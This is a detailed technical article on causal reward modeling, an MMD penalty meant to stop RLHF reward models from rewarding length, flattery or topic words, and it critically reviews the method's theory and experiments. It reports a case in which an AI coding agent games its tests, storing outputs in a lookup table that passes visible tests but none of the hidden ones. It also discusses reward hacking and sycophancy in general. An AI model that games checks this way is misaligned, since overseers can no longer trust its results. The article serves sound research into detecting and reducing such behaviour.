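# Causal reward modeling: counterfactual invariance as a remedy for reward hacking in language models

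## How reward models learn the wrong features, and the penalty Wang et al. propose

Causal reward modeling is a method of training the scoring models that guide the fine-tuning of large language models. It aims to stop those scores from depending on irrelevant features, such as a response's length or a flattering opening phrase. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), at Meta and the University of Chicago, describe the method in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They add a penalty to the usual training procedure, and the penalty grows when responses that differ in the unwanted feature receive systematically different scores. They present the method as a remedy for reward hacking, which means gaining a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted to encourage. Whether the penalty removes a feature named in advance is a narrower question, and whether the resulting model should be called "causal"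 is a separate one.

### From human preferences to a reward

The method changes one stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit a language model to people's judgements. In the first stage of RLHF, supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on good examples of the task, such as questions with well-written answers.

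Next, people compare responses. For a prompt $x$ they see two responses and mark one as chosen, $y_w$, and the other as rejected, $y_l$. Developers use these preference pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number $r(x,y)$. It is usually the fine-tuned language model itself with a new final layer that produces a single score. The pairs record only which response won, so training needs a rule that connects scores to wins. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

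$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives the leader 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the real outcome:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

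In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. This limit keeps the policy from drifting far, but it cannot tell a good gain in reward from a bad one.

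### How a correlation becomes a reward

The Bradley-Terry loss does not separate the reasons for a preference from features that merely accompany it. Length is the standard example, and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traces its effects through the whole training procedure. One of the paper's datasets was WebGPT, which has about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. The longer answer won in only 55.7% of pairs, but even that lets a reward model lower its loss by using length. A model with no information except which answer is longer does best by scoring that answer about 0.23 points higher, which reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.687.

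The trained reward model favored length much more than the data did. Across sets of eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The model learned length easily but had difficulty with other features. Singhal and colleagues traced the correlation to the course of training, when the model's score differences stayed close to zero on most pairs and its strong predictions followed length, including the wrong ones.

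PPO then trained the policy to maximize the reward model's score, and the policy's average answer grew from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length before and after PPO, only 2% of the reward gain remained. They also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used, though such judges may themselves favour long answers. The effect varies by dataset. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, about half of the reward gain was unrelated to length.

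These experiments used older 7-billion-parameter models, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined the data behind four more recent reward models. When only one of two responses used list formatting, annotators chose that one 65.5% of the time. On test pairs that exaggerated one stylistic feature at a time, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The direction of the bias can also change. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared five reward models on school mathematics problems. The oldest picked the correct answer more often when it was the wordier one (84% against 50%), while the four newer models all did better when it was the more concise one. Deducting a fixed amount per word would counter the oldest model's bias but worsen the bias in the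 newer models.

Reward hacking also happens without a learned reward model. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents programming tasks with a visible set of tests and kept a second set hidden. When asked for a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure dropped it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

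A penalty on a reward model cannot help here, because the score is a count of passed tests. It was not learned from human preferences, so correlations in preference data could not have distorted it. This limit matters in practice because programmed checks of this sort have become an essential part of training reasoning models, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code*. Wang and colleagues describe their approach as "a comprehensive solution to reward hacking", but at most it could be one for hacking that exploits a learned reward model.

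### What it would mean for length not to matter

The property they want that reward model to have comes from earlier work on text classifiers. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, asked what it means for a prediction to ignore a feature, and answered in terms of what would have happened had the feature been different. For reward models the definition runs as follows. Let $Z$ be the spurious factor, for instance length, and $T$ the prompt together with its response. Write $T(z)$ for the prompt and response that would have existed had $Z$ taken the value $z$, with all else unchanged. A reward model $r$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

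$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z'$$

The condition applies to each response separately. For example, a 100-token answer must get the same reward as the answer its writer would have given to the same question, with the same knowledge and care, if it had been 50 tokens long.

The developer decides which features count as spurious. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that by "true" causality they mean what the user believes to be true, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding length can be legitimate when it brings more information.

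The causal diagram in *Beyond Reward Hacking* shows how the spurious factor gets into the labels. A response has a true reward, and the true reward influences which response the annotator prefers. There is also an arrow straight from $Z$ to the preference label, which stands for annotators who favor, say, long answers as such. The diagram divides the prompt and response into three parts by their causal relations:

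- a part that $Z$ does not influence, written $T^{Z,\perp}$ (with length as $Z$, perhaps whether the central claim of an answer is correct);
- a part that $Z$ influences and that in turn affects the preference (useful detail that only a longer answer has room for);
- a part that has no effect on the preference at all (padding, for example).

A reward model is counterfactually invariant exactly when it relies on the first part alone. The parts are only needed for this argument, so nobody has to identify them in an actual text. The drawback is that an invariant model must also ignore useful detail in the second part if it is there because the response is longer.

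Training such a model directly would require pairs of responses that differ only in $Z$ and whatever $Z$ changes. Wang and colleagues consider these too hard to create, for example when a response of length 100 needs a counterpart of length 50. This is now less of an obstacle. Bharadwaj and colleagues made approximate pairs by having a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature and then rewrite them back, so that both responses in a pair carried the marks of rewriting.

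Without them, Wang and colleagues use a condition they can measure in ordinary preference data. In their diagram, the first part of the response is statistically independent of $Z$, so a reward that relies only on that part must also be independent of $Z$. If $Z$ is length, for example, knowing a response's length would not help predict its reward. They enforce this independence in the hope that the reward model will also be invariant. They acknowledge that a model can satisfy the condition without being invariant, although every invariant model satisfies it.

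### The penalty, step by step

Training proceeds as for a vanilla reward model, with these additions:

1. Choose the spurious factor and measure it in every response. For length this means counting tokens, and for flattery it can mean checking whether a certain phrase occurs.
2. Sort the responses into $M$ bins by that measurement. A yes-or-no factor needs two bins. For length, Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30, and for demographic terms they used 60, one for each combination of age, gender and race categories.
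3. Score the responses with the current reward model and collect the rewards in each bin.
4. For every pair of bins, compute the distance between the two sets of rewards.
5. Add up the distances, multiply the sum by a weight $\lambda$, add the result to the Bradley-Terry loss, and update the model to reduce the total.

The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

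where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. PPO afterwards uses the finished model like any other. The result is a causal reward model, or CRM.

The distance in step 4 is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed to decide whether two samples come from different distributions. They define it as the largest difference in average value that any function from a certain smooth class can show between the two distributions. Nobody has to search through the functions, because the squared MMD reduces to averages of a kernel $k(a,b)$, a measure of how similar two values are:

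$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y) + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from $Q$. The formula sets similarity within each group against similarity between the groups. (Wang and colleagues write MMD for the squared quantity.)

Suppose every reward in the short bin is 0 and every reward in the long bin is 1, and take a Gaussian kernel of width 1, $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. All values within a bin are identical, so the average similarity within each bin is 1. The similarity between the bins is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$, so the squared MMD is $1 - 2 \times 0.607 + 1 \approx 0.79$. With a gap of 0.1 instead of 1, it would be about 0.01, and it cannot exceed 2 however wide the gap becomes. MMD also detects differences between distributions with the same mean. If one bin holds only rewards of 0.5 and the other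 holds equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the squared MMD is still about 0.04. Because the distance has no sign, the penalty applies equally to a preference for long responses and a preference for short ones.

The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy on the preference pairs and similarity between bins. For length, Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 100. The effect of a given value depends on the number of bins, because the formula adds the distances between pairs of bins without averaging them. Ten bins make 45 distinct pairs, and 30 bins make 435. More bins also leave fewer responses in each. Veitch and colleagues compute their penalty on each small batch of training data. If the CRM does the same, a batch of 128 preference pairs has 256 responses, an average of eight or nine for each of 30 length bins, and distances estimated from so few responses are noisy.

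It is not quite clear whether the penalty acts on the model's internal representation or on the reward, so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose. When Wang et al. first write the sum over bins, they apply it to $f(T)$, which they define as the representation of the prompt and response, a long list of numbers from which the final layer computes the reward. In the full objective they apply it to the reward. Penalizing the representation is stricter, because if the representation has the same distribution in every bin, so does anything computed from it. The reward can have the same distribution in every bin even if the representation still encodes length in detail. In commenting on the objective, they describe the penalty in terms of reward predictions, which favors the second reading, but they return to the representation in the appendix on discrimination.

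### Chosen and rejected responses

The objective above uses the unconditional penalty, which compares bins over all responses together. Wang and colleagues also test a conditional penalty, which compares bins separately within the chosen and rejected responses and adds the two results. Both forms come from Veitch and colleagues, who call the unconditional one marginal and argue that the causal structure of the data determines which is right. Wang and colleagues give a more practical reason for trying the conditional penalty, which is that it usually matters only whether the policy can produce the chosen responses.

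The unconditional and conditional penalties can differ for the same model. Suppose annotators choose 60 of 100 long responses and 40 of 100 short ones, and a reward model matches their labels perfectly, giving 1 to every chosen response and 0 to every rejected one. The average reward is 0.6 in the long bin and 0.4 in the short one, so the unconditional penalty is positive (about 0.03 with the same kernel) and pushes the model away from the labels. The conditional penalty is zero, because chosen responses score 1 and rejected ones score 0 at either length. That is the correct result if annotators chose the long responses on their merits, but if they chose them for being long, the conditional penalty leaves in part of the bias that the method is meant to remove.

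In an appendix, Wang and colleagues extend the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, the implicit reward of a response comes from the ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. They add the same sum over bins, applied to that ratio, but report no experiment with it.

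## What the mathematics does and does not guarantee

The choice between the unconditional and the conditional penalty rests on a theorem that Veitch and colleagues proved for text classifiers. The theorem establishes which kind of independence from the spurious factor $Z$ follows from counterfactual invariance. The method also needs the converse, that this independence implies invariance, which the theorem does not establish.

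### Which independence follows from invariance

The kind of independence depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. When shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it is helpful, the text causes the label. When a reviewer chooses a star rating and then writes a review to explain it, the label causes the text.

The reason $Z$ and the label are associated also matters. They may have a common cause, which statisticians call confounding. For example, people who review books may write more cheerfully than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also vote reviews helpful more often. Or the association may come from how the data were collected, which is called selection. If a dataset excludes films with fewer than 100 reviews, it might contain most of the romantic comedies but only the excellent horror films, so genre would predict the rating.

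| How the data arose | What invariance implies | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Predictions are independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label | Conditional |
| The text causes the label, possibly with confounding but no selection | Predictions are independent of $Z$ over all examples | Unconditional |
| The text causes the label, possibly with selection but no confounding | Predictions are independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label | Conditional |

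The last row also requires the assumption that the association is "purely spurious". This means that once $Z$ is known, only the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence gives further information about the label.

The proof uses the fact that an invariant classifier relies only on the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence, so its predictions are independent of $Z$ whenever that part is. If the text causes the label and there is no selection, that part is independent of $Z$ in the data as a whole, but it can depend on $Z$ among examples with the same label. For example, among responses that won their comparison, a long one may have won partly on length, so on average it needed less quality than a short one. If the label causes the text instead, that part depends on $Z$ in the data as a whole, because $Z$ predicts the label and the label shapes the text, but it is independent of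 $Z$ among examples with the same label.

In the causal diagram of Wang and colleagues, the text causes the preference label and $Z$ also affects the label directly. Invariance then implies, as they say, that the reward is independent of $Z$, but not that it is independent of $Z$ given the label. If annotators favor length as such, an invariant reward model gives long winners lower scores on average than short winners. The conditional penalty pushes the model to remove this difference by rewarding length. The theorem also covers only one text with one label. Wang and colleagues apply it without a new proof to preference pairs, where each response's label also depends on the other response.

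Veitch and colleagues tested what happens when the penalty does not match the data. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to predict from Amazon reviews whether a product was tagged "Clothing". $Z$ was the review's sentiment, positive or negative, and they sampled the reviews so that sentiment predicted the tag. A product's category affects what people write about it, so the label causes the text and the conditional penalty matches. After training, they swapped positive adjectives for negative ones, and vice versa, and measured how much the predictions changed. The conditional penalty made the predictions less sensitive to the swaps, but the unconditional penalty made them more sensitive. When the task was to predict helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label, the unconditional penalty matched and reduced sensitivity.

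A mismatched penalty is not always harmful. In a synthetic test, the researchers attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words and later switched the suffixes. The switch changed 1.4% of predicted labels under the best conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best unconditional one. A strong unconditional penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but only at very low accuracy.

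### The flattery data and the collapse of scores

In their flattery experiment, Wang and colleagues paired a correct and an incorrect answer to each question and labeled the correct one as the chosen response. They then added "Yes, you are right." to the start of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. Because the label determined how likely the phrase was, the theorem implies that the conditional penalty is the right one.

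A small calculation, which appears in neither paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose true quality is +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one, and a perfectly invariant reward model outputs these values. The phrase appears in 80 of 100 chosen responses and 20 of 100 rejected ones. The average reward is (80 − 20)/100 = +0.6 with the phrase and −0.6 without it. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the squared MMD between the two groups is 0.62, so the unconditional penalty raises the loss of an unbiased model. The conditional penalty is zero, as in the earlier example of long and short responses.

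A model can lower the unconditional penalty by moving its scores closer together, which loses information about quality. It can also deduct points for the phrase. Deducting 1.2 points makes the two averages equal and reduces the squared MMD to 0.21, but the model is then biased against the phrase and no longer invariant. A similar effect may explain why the mismatched penalty made the clothing classifier more sensitive. The calculation also fits Wang and colleagues' result that the conditional penalty reduced flattery much more than the unconditional one.

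Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, but they misdescribe the method. They say that it minimizes the MMD between chosen and rejected responses, and so risks collapsing the scores of groups that really differ. The penalty instead compares responses with different values of $Z$. A penalty on the difference between chosen and rejected responses would work directly against the Bradley-Terry loss.

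The objection does apply to the unconditional penalty when $Z$ and quality are correlated in the data. In the flattery data, responses with the phrase are mostly good and those without it mostly bad, so bringing the two groups' scores together removes real differences in quality. Even a conditional penalty can do damage if its weight is too large. When Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, an excessive penalty produced a classifier that gave the same answer for every input. Li and colleagues did not check whether scores collapse in practice, since they left the CRM out of their experiments because its code was not public.

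### Equal distributions without invariance

Even the matching penalty only makes groups of responses alike, whereas invariance is a property of each response. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) give a simple example in which the groups match but invariance fails. Let $Z$ and a hidden factor each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let the outcome be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The outcome is 1 half of the time at either value of $Z$, but changing $Z$ would always reverse it.

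A reward model could behave in this way if it gave long answers a reward of 1 and short answers a reward of 0 on half of the prompts, and did the opposite on the other half. If both halves have the same mix of lengths, long and short answers have identical reward distributions and the penalty is zero. But changing any answer from long to short, or the reverse, would change its reward.

If the reward is either 0 or 1, each response is one of four types: its reward is always 1, always 0, 1 only if the response is long, or 1 only if it is short. The data show only the share of 1s among long responses and among short ones. When both shares are one half, the responses could all be of the first two types, all of the last two, or any mixture, so the proportion with an invariant reward can be anything from 0% to 100%. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions guarantees a minimum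 for this proportion.

They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant only if it uses nothing that $Z$ affects. If $Z$ affects everything, only a constant function qualifies. This is a bigger problem for length than for flattery. Adding a flattering phrase at the start doesn't change the rest of the answer, so a reward model can score only the rest. Halving an answer's length may change nearly every sentence, which leaves a strictly invariant model little to base a score on.

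Researchers in algorithmic fairness have had the same dispute. When $Z$ is a protected attribute such as race, they call counterfactual invariance "counterfactual fairness" and unconditional independence "demographic parity". Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two are basically equivalent. Silva (2024) answered with a counterexample in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

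In Silva's example, a measurement follows a bell curve in each of two groups, and each person's prediction is their standing within their own group (the distance from the group's mean in standard deviations). These predictions have the same distribution in both groups. Whether a person would have had the same standing in the other group depends on the correlation between their actual measurement and the one they would have had there. If that correlation is 1, their standing would be the same, and if it is 0, the two standings are unrelated. The correlation cannot be estimated from data, because nobody is observed in both groups.

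*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that independence and invariance are equivalent in certain causal structures if no causal effects exactly cancel out, an assumption known as faithfulness. This partly justifies the step from independence to invariance. The coin-toss case violates faithfulness because the effect of $Z$ in half of the cases exactly cancels its effect in the other half.

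Faithfulness is plausible for processes that nobody has tuned, since an exact cancellation would be a coincidence. It is less plausible for a reward model penalized for any visible dependence on $Z$, because cancellation is one way to reduce the penalty. Silva similarly says that constructing a predictor to be independent of an attribute is like creating an unfaithful distribution.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) say in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that approaches like Wang and colleagues' may lack formal guarantees, and they offer a theorem for a different method. They assume that hidden variables generate the text, that the text determines these variables, and that any event involving the spurious variables has a different probability for at least two values of $Z$. Under these conditions, a model that learns to reproduce the text can recover the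 part of the hidden variables that is independent of $Z$.

The last assumption, which rules out cancellation, is very demanding. Suppose $Z$ has two values, and switching from one to the other moves the mean of a normally distributed hidden variable from 0 to 1, while its standard deviation stays at 1. The variable falls between 0 and 1 with a probability of 34% in both cases, so the assumption fails. A reward of 1 inside that range and 0 outside would be independent of $Z$ but not invariant.

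The reasons to expect the penalty to produce invariance are therefore mainly experimental. Researchers can test for invariance by making approximate counterfactuals of a text, which they can't do with race. The best evidence that a matching penalty brings a model closer to invariance comes from Veitch and colleagues, who swapped single words in reviews, a much simpler change than altering the length of an answer.

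### What bins and pooled prompts can hide

The penalty may also miss a bias because it sorts lengths into bins and pools responses to different prompts. The following example is not from the literature. Prompt A has answers of 100 and 120 words, and prompt B has answers of 300 and 360 words. A reward model that judges by length alone gives 1 to the longer answer to each prompt and 0 to the shorter one. If two bins meet at 200 words, each contains one reward of 0 and one of 1, so the distributions are identical and the unconditional penalty is zero. If annotators also chose the longer answer both times, the conditional penalty is zero as well.

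Finer bins detect the bias in this example. With boundaries at 110, 200 and 330 words, every answer has its own bin, and four of the six distances between bins are 0.79 instead of zero. Finer bins may not help in a large dataset, though. If prompts need answers of many different lengths, a bin of 115 to 125 words will contain the longer answers to some prompts and the shorter answers to others. When these are about equally common in every bin, the penalty is close to zero however narrow the bins are.

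Pooling also means that the MMD can change when the model's preferences do not. Adding 1 to both rewards for prompt B, for example, leaves the preferences unchanged but raises the squared MMD between the two original bins from 0 to 0.43. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a simpler, linear measure of how much a reward depends on a feature. Preference data determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. These constants change the pooled measure but not the optimal policy under the reward and the KL limit. Training can therefore reduce the MMD penalty by raising or lowering the scores for whole prompts, while the model continues to prefer the longer answer to each one. Lamparth and colleagues give a version of their measure that these constants do not affect, and Li and colleagues' own method, DIR, uses the relative length of the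 two responses in each pair.

### When the spurious factor carries information

If training does produce an invariant model, Veitch and colleagues give a guarantee for new data in which the association between $Z$ and the label has changed but the causal relations and the overall share of each label have not. Under conditions similar to those in the table, the invariant predictor that is most accurate on the training data is also the most accurate invariant predictor on the new data. This guarantee does not extend to reinforcement learning, where the policy changes how responses are generated as well as how $Z$ is associated with the label.

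The best invariant predictor may also be worse than one that uses $Z$. Veitch and colleagues prove this with an example in which the text contains a single feature, present only when the label and $Z$ are both 1. If the feature is present, the label must be 1. But the feature would have been absent if $Z$ had been 0, so an invariant predictor must ignore it and make the same prediction for every text.

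For a reward model, the feature might be a complete proof, which appears only if the writer understands the problem and has enough room. Veitch and colleagues show that invariance gives the best worst-case accuracy if the association is purely spurious and no value of $Z$ completely determines the label. Length is unlikely to meet the first condition, since Lamparth and colleagues note that features of this kind are partly informative about quality.

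A different problem arises when $Z$ and quality share a common cause. The theorem requires the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence to be statistically independent of $Z$, and Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Suppose answers to medical questions are long and 80% of them are correct, while answers to film trivia are short and 50% are correct. A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones is invariant to length, but it averages 0.8 for the long answers and 0.5 for the short ones. The squared MMD between the two groups' rewards is 0.07, so the unconditional penalty pushes the model away from this reward even though nothing is wrong with it. Veitch and colleagues call their procedure "overly conservative" in such cases because it discards more information than necessary.

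This is less serious for reward models than for classifiers, because a reward model can shift the scores of all answers to a prompt equally without changing any preference. For example, subtracting 0.3 from every score on medical questions reduces the squared MMD to about 0.01. Such a shift does not work when the common cause varies among answers to the same prompt. If careful writers produce answers that are both longer and more accurate, the model can reduce the penalty only by giving less credit for accuracy or by deducting points for length.

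## The paper's four experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on flattery, length, topic words and demographic discrimination. In each experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on example responses, trained reward models with and without the penalty, and ran PPO against each reward model. With one exception, the results describe the policy PPO produced, so they also depend on the starting model and the PPO settings.

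### Flattery

The questions come from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study of how often AI assistants tell users what they want to hear. In one of its tests, the user adds a hesitant opinion to a question, either suggesting the correct answer, doubting it, or suggesting an incorrect one. Incorrect suggestions reduced the assistants' accuracy by up to 27%.

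Wang and colleagues used only the version in which the user suggests the correct answer. They built 1,727 examples and planted "Yes, you are right." mostly in the chosen responses. Because this was little data for fine-tuning, they added conversations from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. After PPO, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. Averaged over three PPO runs, the share was 92.67% with the vanilla reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional penalty, which suits the way they planted the phrase. These figures are consistent with a test set of only 91 prompts, but the gaps between them are too large to be sampling error.

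The size of the effect is harder to judge, because a few responses without the phrase are enough to change the result for a prompt. If every response independently had the same probability of containing the phrase, 92.67% would correspond to a rate of 99.8% per response, and 19.78% to 96.8%. The probability probably differs between prompts, so the real fall may be much larger, but the published figures don't rule out a policy that still uses the phrase nearly all the time.

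They also don't show whether the reward model became invariant. An invariant reward gives PPO no reason to add or remove the phrase, so the policy should use it about as often as the starting model did. Wang and colleagues say the starting model tended to produce the phrase by default, but they don't say how often. If it used the phrase in 80% of responses, like the chosen responses it was trained on, it would almost never have done so 50 times out of 50, so a result of 19.78% would suggest that the conditional CRM still rewards the phrase. If the starting model used the phrase almost every time, the same result would suggest that the CRM penalizes it.

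The user is right in every prompt, so "Yes, you are right." is always true, and a policy that stops writing it has not become more honest. To test for sycophancy in the usual sense, the researchers would have needed prompts with incorrect suggestions, which Sharma's team had already written, and a measure of whether the answers were correct. They report neither. The experiment shows that the penalty can reduce the use of a planted phrase, but it does not test whether the penalty reduces agreement with users' mistakes. *One Bias After Another* reports that sycophancy is still a problem in high-quality reward models.

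### Length

In the length experiment, Wang and colleagues used preference data from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with pairs of responses. They tried 60 combinations of three numbers of bins, five penalty weights and four strengths of the KL limit. The baseline was a vanilla reward model with a length penalty, a deduction from the reward during PPO that grows with the length of the response. For the baseline, they tried 56 combinations of seven sizes of length penalty (including zero), two learning rates and the same four KL strengths.

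They compared each policy's responses with those of the starting model and computed

$$\text{score} = 50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

They call this score a win rate, but a policy with 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 ties has a win rate of 60% and a score of 80, on a scale from −50 to 150. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, had used the same formula with GPT-4 as the judge. Because GPT-4 favors long answers, they plotted score against average length and looked at the Pareto front, the runs that no other run beats on both score and length. A method with a higher front gets better scores at the same length, so longer answers cannot explain its advantage.

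Both kinds of CRM did better than the baseline by this measure. Wang and colleagues present the result only as plots, without stating the size of the advantage or estimating random variation. One plot shows a smoothed average of all the runs, which depends on how many poor settings each method's runs included. The Pareto front avoids this problem, but it favors lucky runs because it keeps only the best ones.

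The length penalty may also have been too weak for a fair comparison. Its largest value was 0.001. If this is a deduction per token, as in *ODIN*, 100 extra tokens lower an answer's score by 0.1 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.1-point lead raises the chance of being preferred only from 50% to 52.5%. A stronger baseline was available in *ODIN*, which trains a reward model with two outputs, one of which absorbs the effect of length and is then discarded. This method had already beaten a length penalty on plots of this kind. Wang and colleagues discuss it as related work but did not run it.

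This experiment also includes the paper's only direct examination of a reward model. The researchers sampled 50 responses per prompt, ranked them by reward and calculated the average length at each rank. As the penalty weight rose from 0 to 3, shorter responses moved up the ranking. They interpret this as a reduced bias toward length, which is correct up to a point. If length were unrelated to quality among the 50 responses, an invariant model would produce the same average length at every rank. A model that ranks the shortest responses first has acquired a bias toward short responses, which the penalty can fail to detect because it pools responses to different prompts.

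Other checks can distinguish neutrality from overcorrection. *ODIN* reports accuracy separately for pairs in which people chose the longer response and pairs in which they chose the shorter one. The baseline reward model was right on 86.8% of the first group and 39.3% of the second. The new model was right on 82.4% and 45.4%, so it still favored longer responses. An overcorrected model would do better on the second group than on the first. A more direct check would use pairs written to separate content from verbosity, like the training pairs generated in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025).

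### Topic words

If most reviews that mention food are positive, a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of approval. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, studied this shortcut in restaurant and other business reviews from Yelp, film reviews from IMDB and shoe reviews from Amazon. For each dataset, they had ChatGPT label which reviews mentioned each of three topics. To strengthen the correlation, they filtered the training data so that all remaining reviews on a topic had the same sentiment.

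Wang and colleagues used these labels and a similar filter, and turned the task into preference pairs. The prompt asks the model to classify a review as positive or negative, the chosen response is the correct label, and the rejected response is the wrong one. They measured bias with a formula from Zhou and colleagues:

$$\text{Bias} = (\text{change in accuracy on positive reviews}) - (\text{change in accuracy on negative reviews})$$

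Each change is the accuracy on reviews that mention the topic minus the accuracy on those that do not. If mentions of food raise accuracy on positive reviews by 10 points and lower it on negative reviews by 9, the bias is +19, meaning the model predicts "positive" more often when a review mentions food. The table gives the bias for each topic and the accuracy on reviews that mention it.

| Topic | Bias, vanilla | Bias, conditional | Bias, unconditional | Accuracy (%), vanilla | Accuracy (%), conditional | Accuracy (%), unconditional |
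|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (Yelp) | 18.88 | 0.52 | 6.86 | 71.47 | 99.04 | 98.35 |
| Service (Yelp) | −15.54 | −0.61 | −3.56 | 71.43 | 97.56 | 97.21 |
| Food (Yelp) | 7.31 | 0.71 | −0.86 | 67.48 | 99.09 | 97.57 |
| Music (IMDB) | 13.49 | 2.86 | 9.52 | 73.98 | 55.73 | 88.35 |
| Acting (IMDB) | −20.94 | −7.68 | −13.24 | 71.81 | 60.64 | 86.17 |
| Comedy (IMDB) | 20.09 | 7.99 | 12.41 | 75.78 | 56.35 | 89.45 |
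| Size (Amazon) | −4.05 | −2.37 | −1.58 | 54.08 | 85.87 | 53.26 |
| Color (Amazon) | 15.48 | 2.45 | 3.93 | 72.47 | 80.73 | 70.41 |
| Style (Amazon) | −10.16 | −0.70 | −1.49 | 74.35 | 80.64 | 72.20 |

Both penalties reduced the bias for all nine topics, and the conditional one reduced it more for eight of them. On Yelp, both also raised accuracy to 97% or more. But on IMDB, the conditional penalty cut accuracy to between 56% and 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced test. Guessing also has zero bias, since its accuracy doesn't depend on the topic, so the conditional CRM's low bias on IMDB may mean only that it had become a poor classifier. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on IMDB but left more of the bias in place than the conditional one did. On Amazon, it lowered accuracy slightly compared with the vanilla model.

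The vanilla results are surprisingly poor. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, an older and slightly smaller model, on their own filtered data without any reward model or remedy. It reached about 98% accuracy on Yelp and 96% to 98% on IMDB. Its bias was at most 2.64 on Yelp, and on IMDB it was 4.61 for acting and 0.40 for comedy, lower than under either CRM. The comparison is not exact, because the filtering may have differed, and the Amazon results can't be compared because the earlier study used five rating classes. Still, sentiment classification is easy for a model of this size. Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned their starting model on the correct labels for four epochs (complete passes through the data), and they don't report its accuracy before PPO. If it was high, PPO with the vanilla reward model lowered it, and part of the CRM's advantage may come from more stable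 training.

The filter should have made the model associate acting and style with positive reviews, but the vanilla model's bias in the table is negative for both. The planted correlation does not explain those two biases, so their decline is weak evidence that the penalty removed that correlation.

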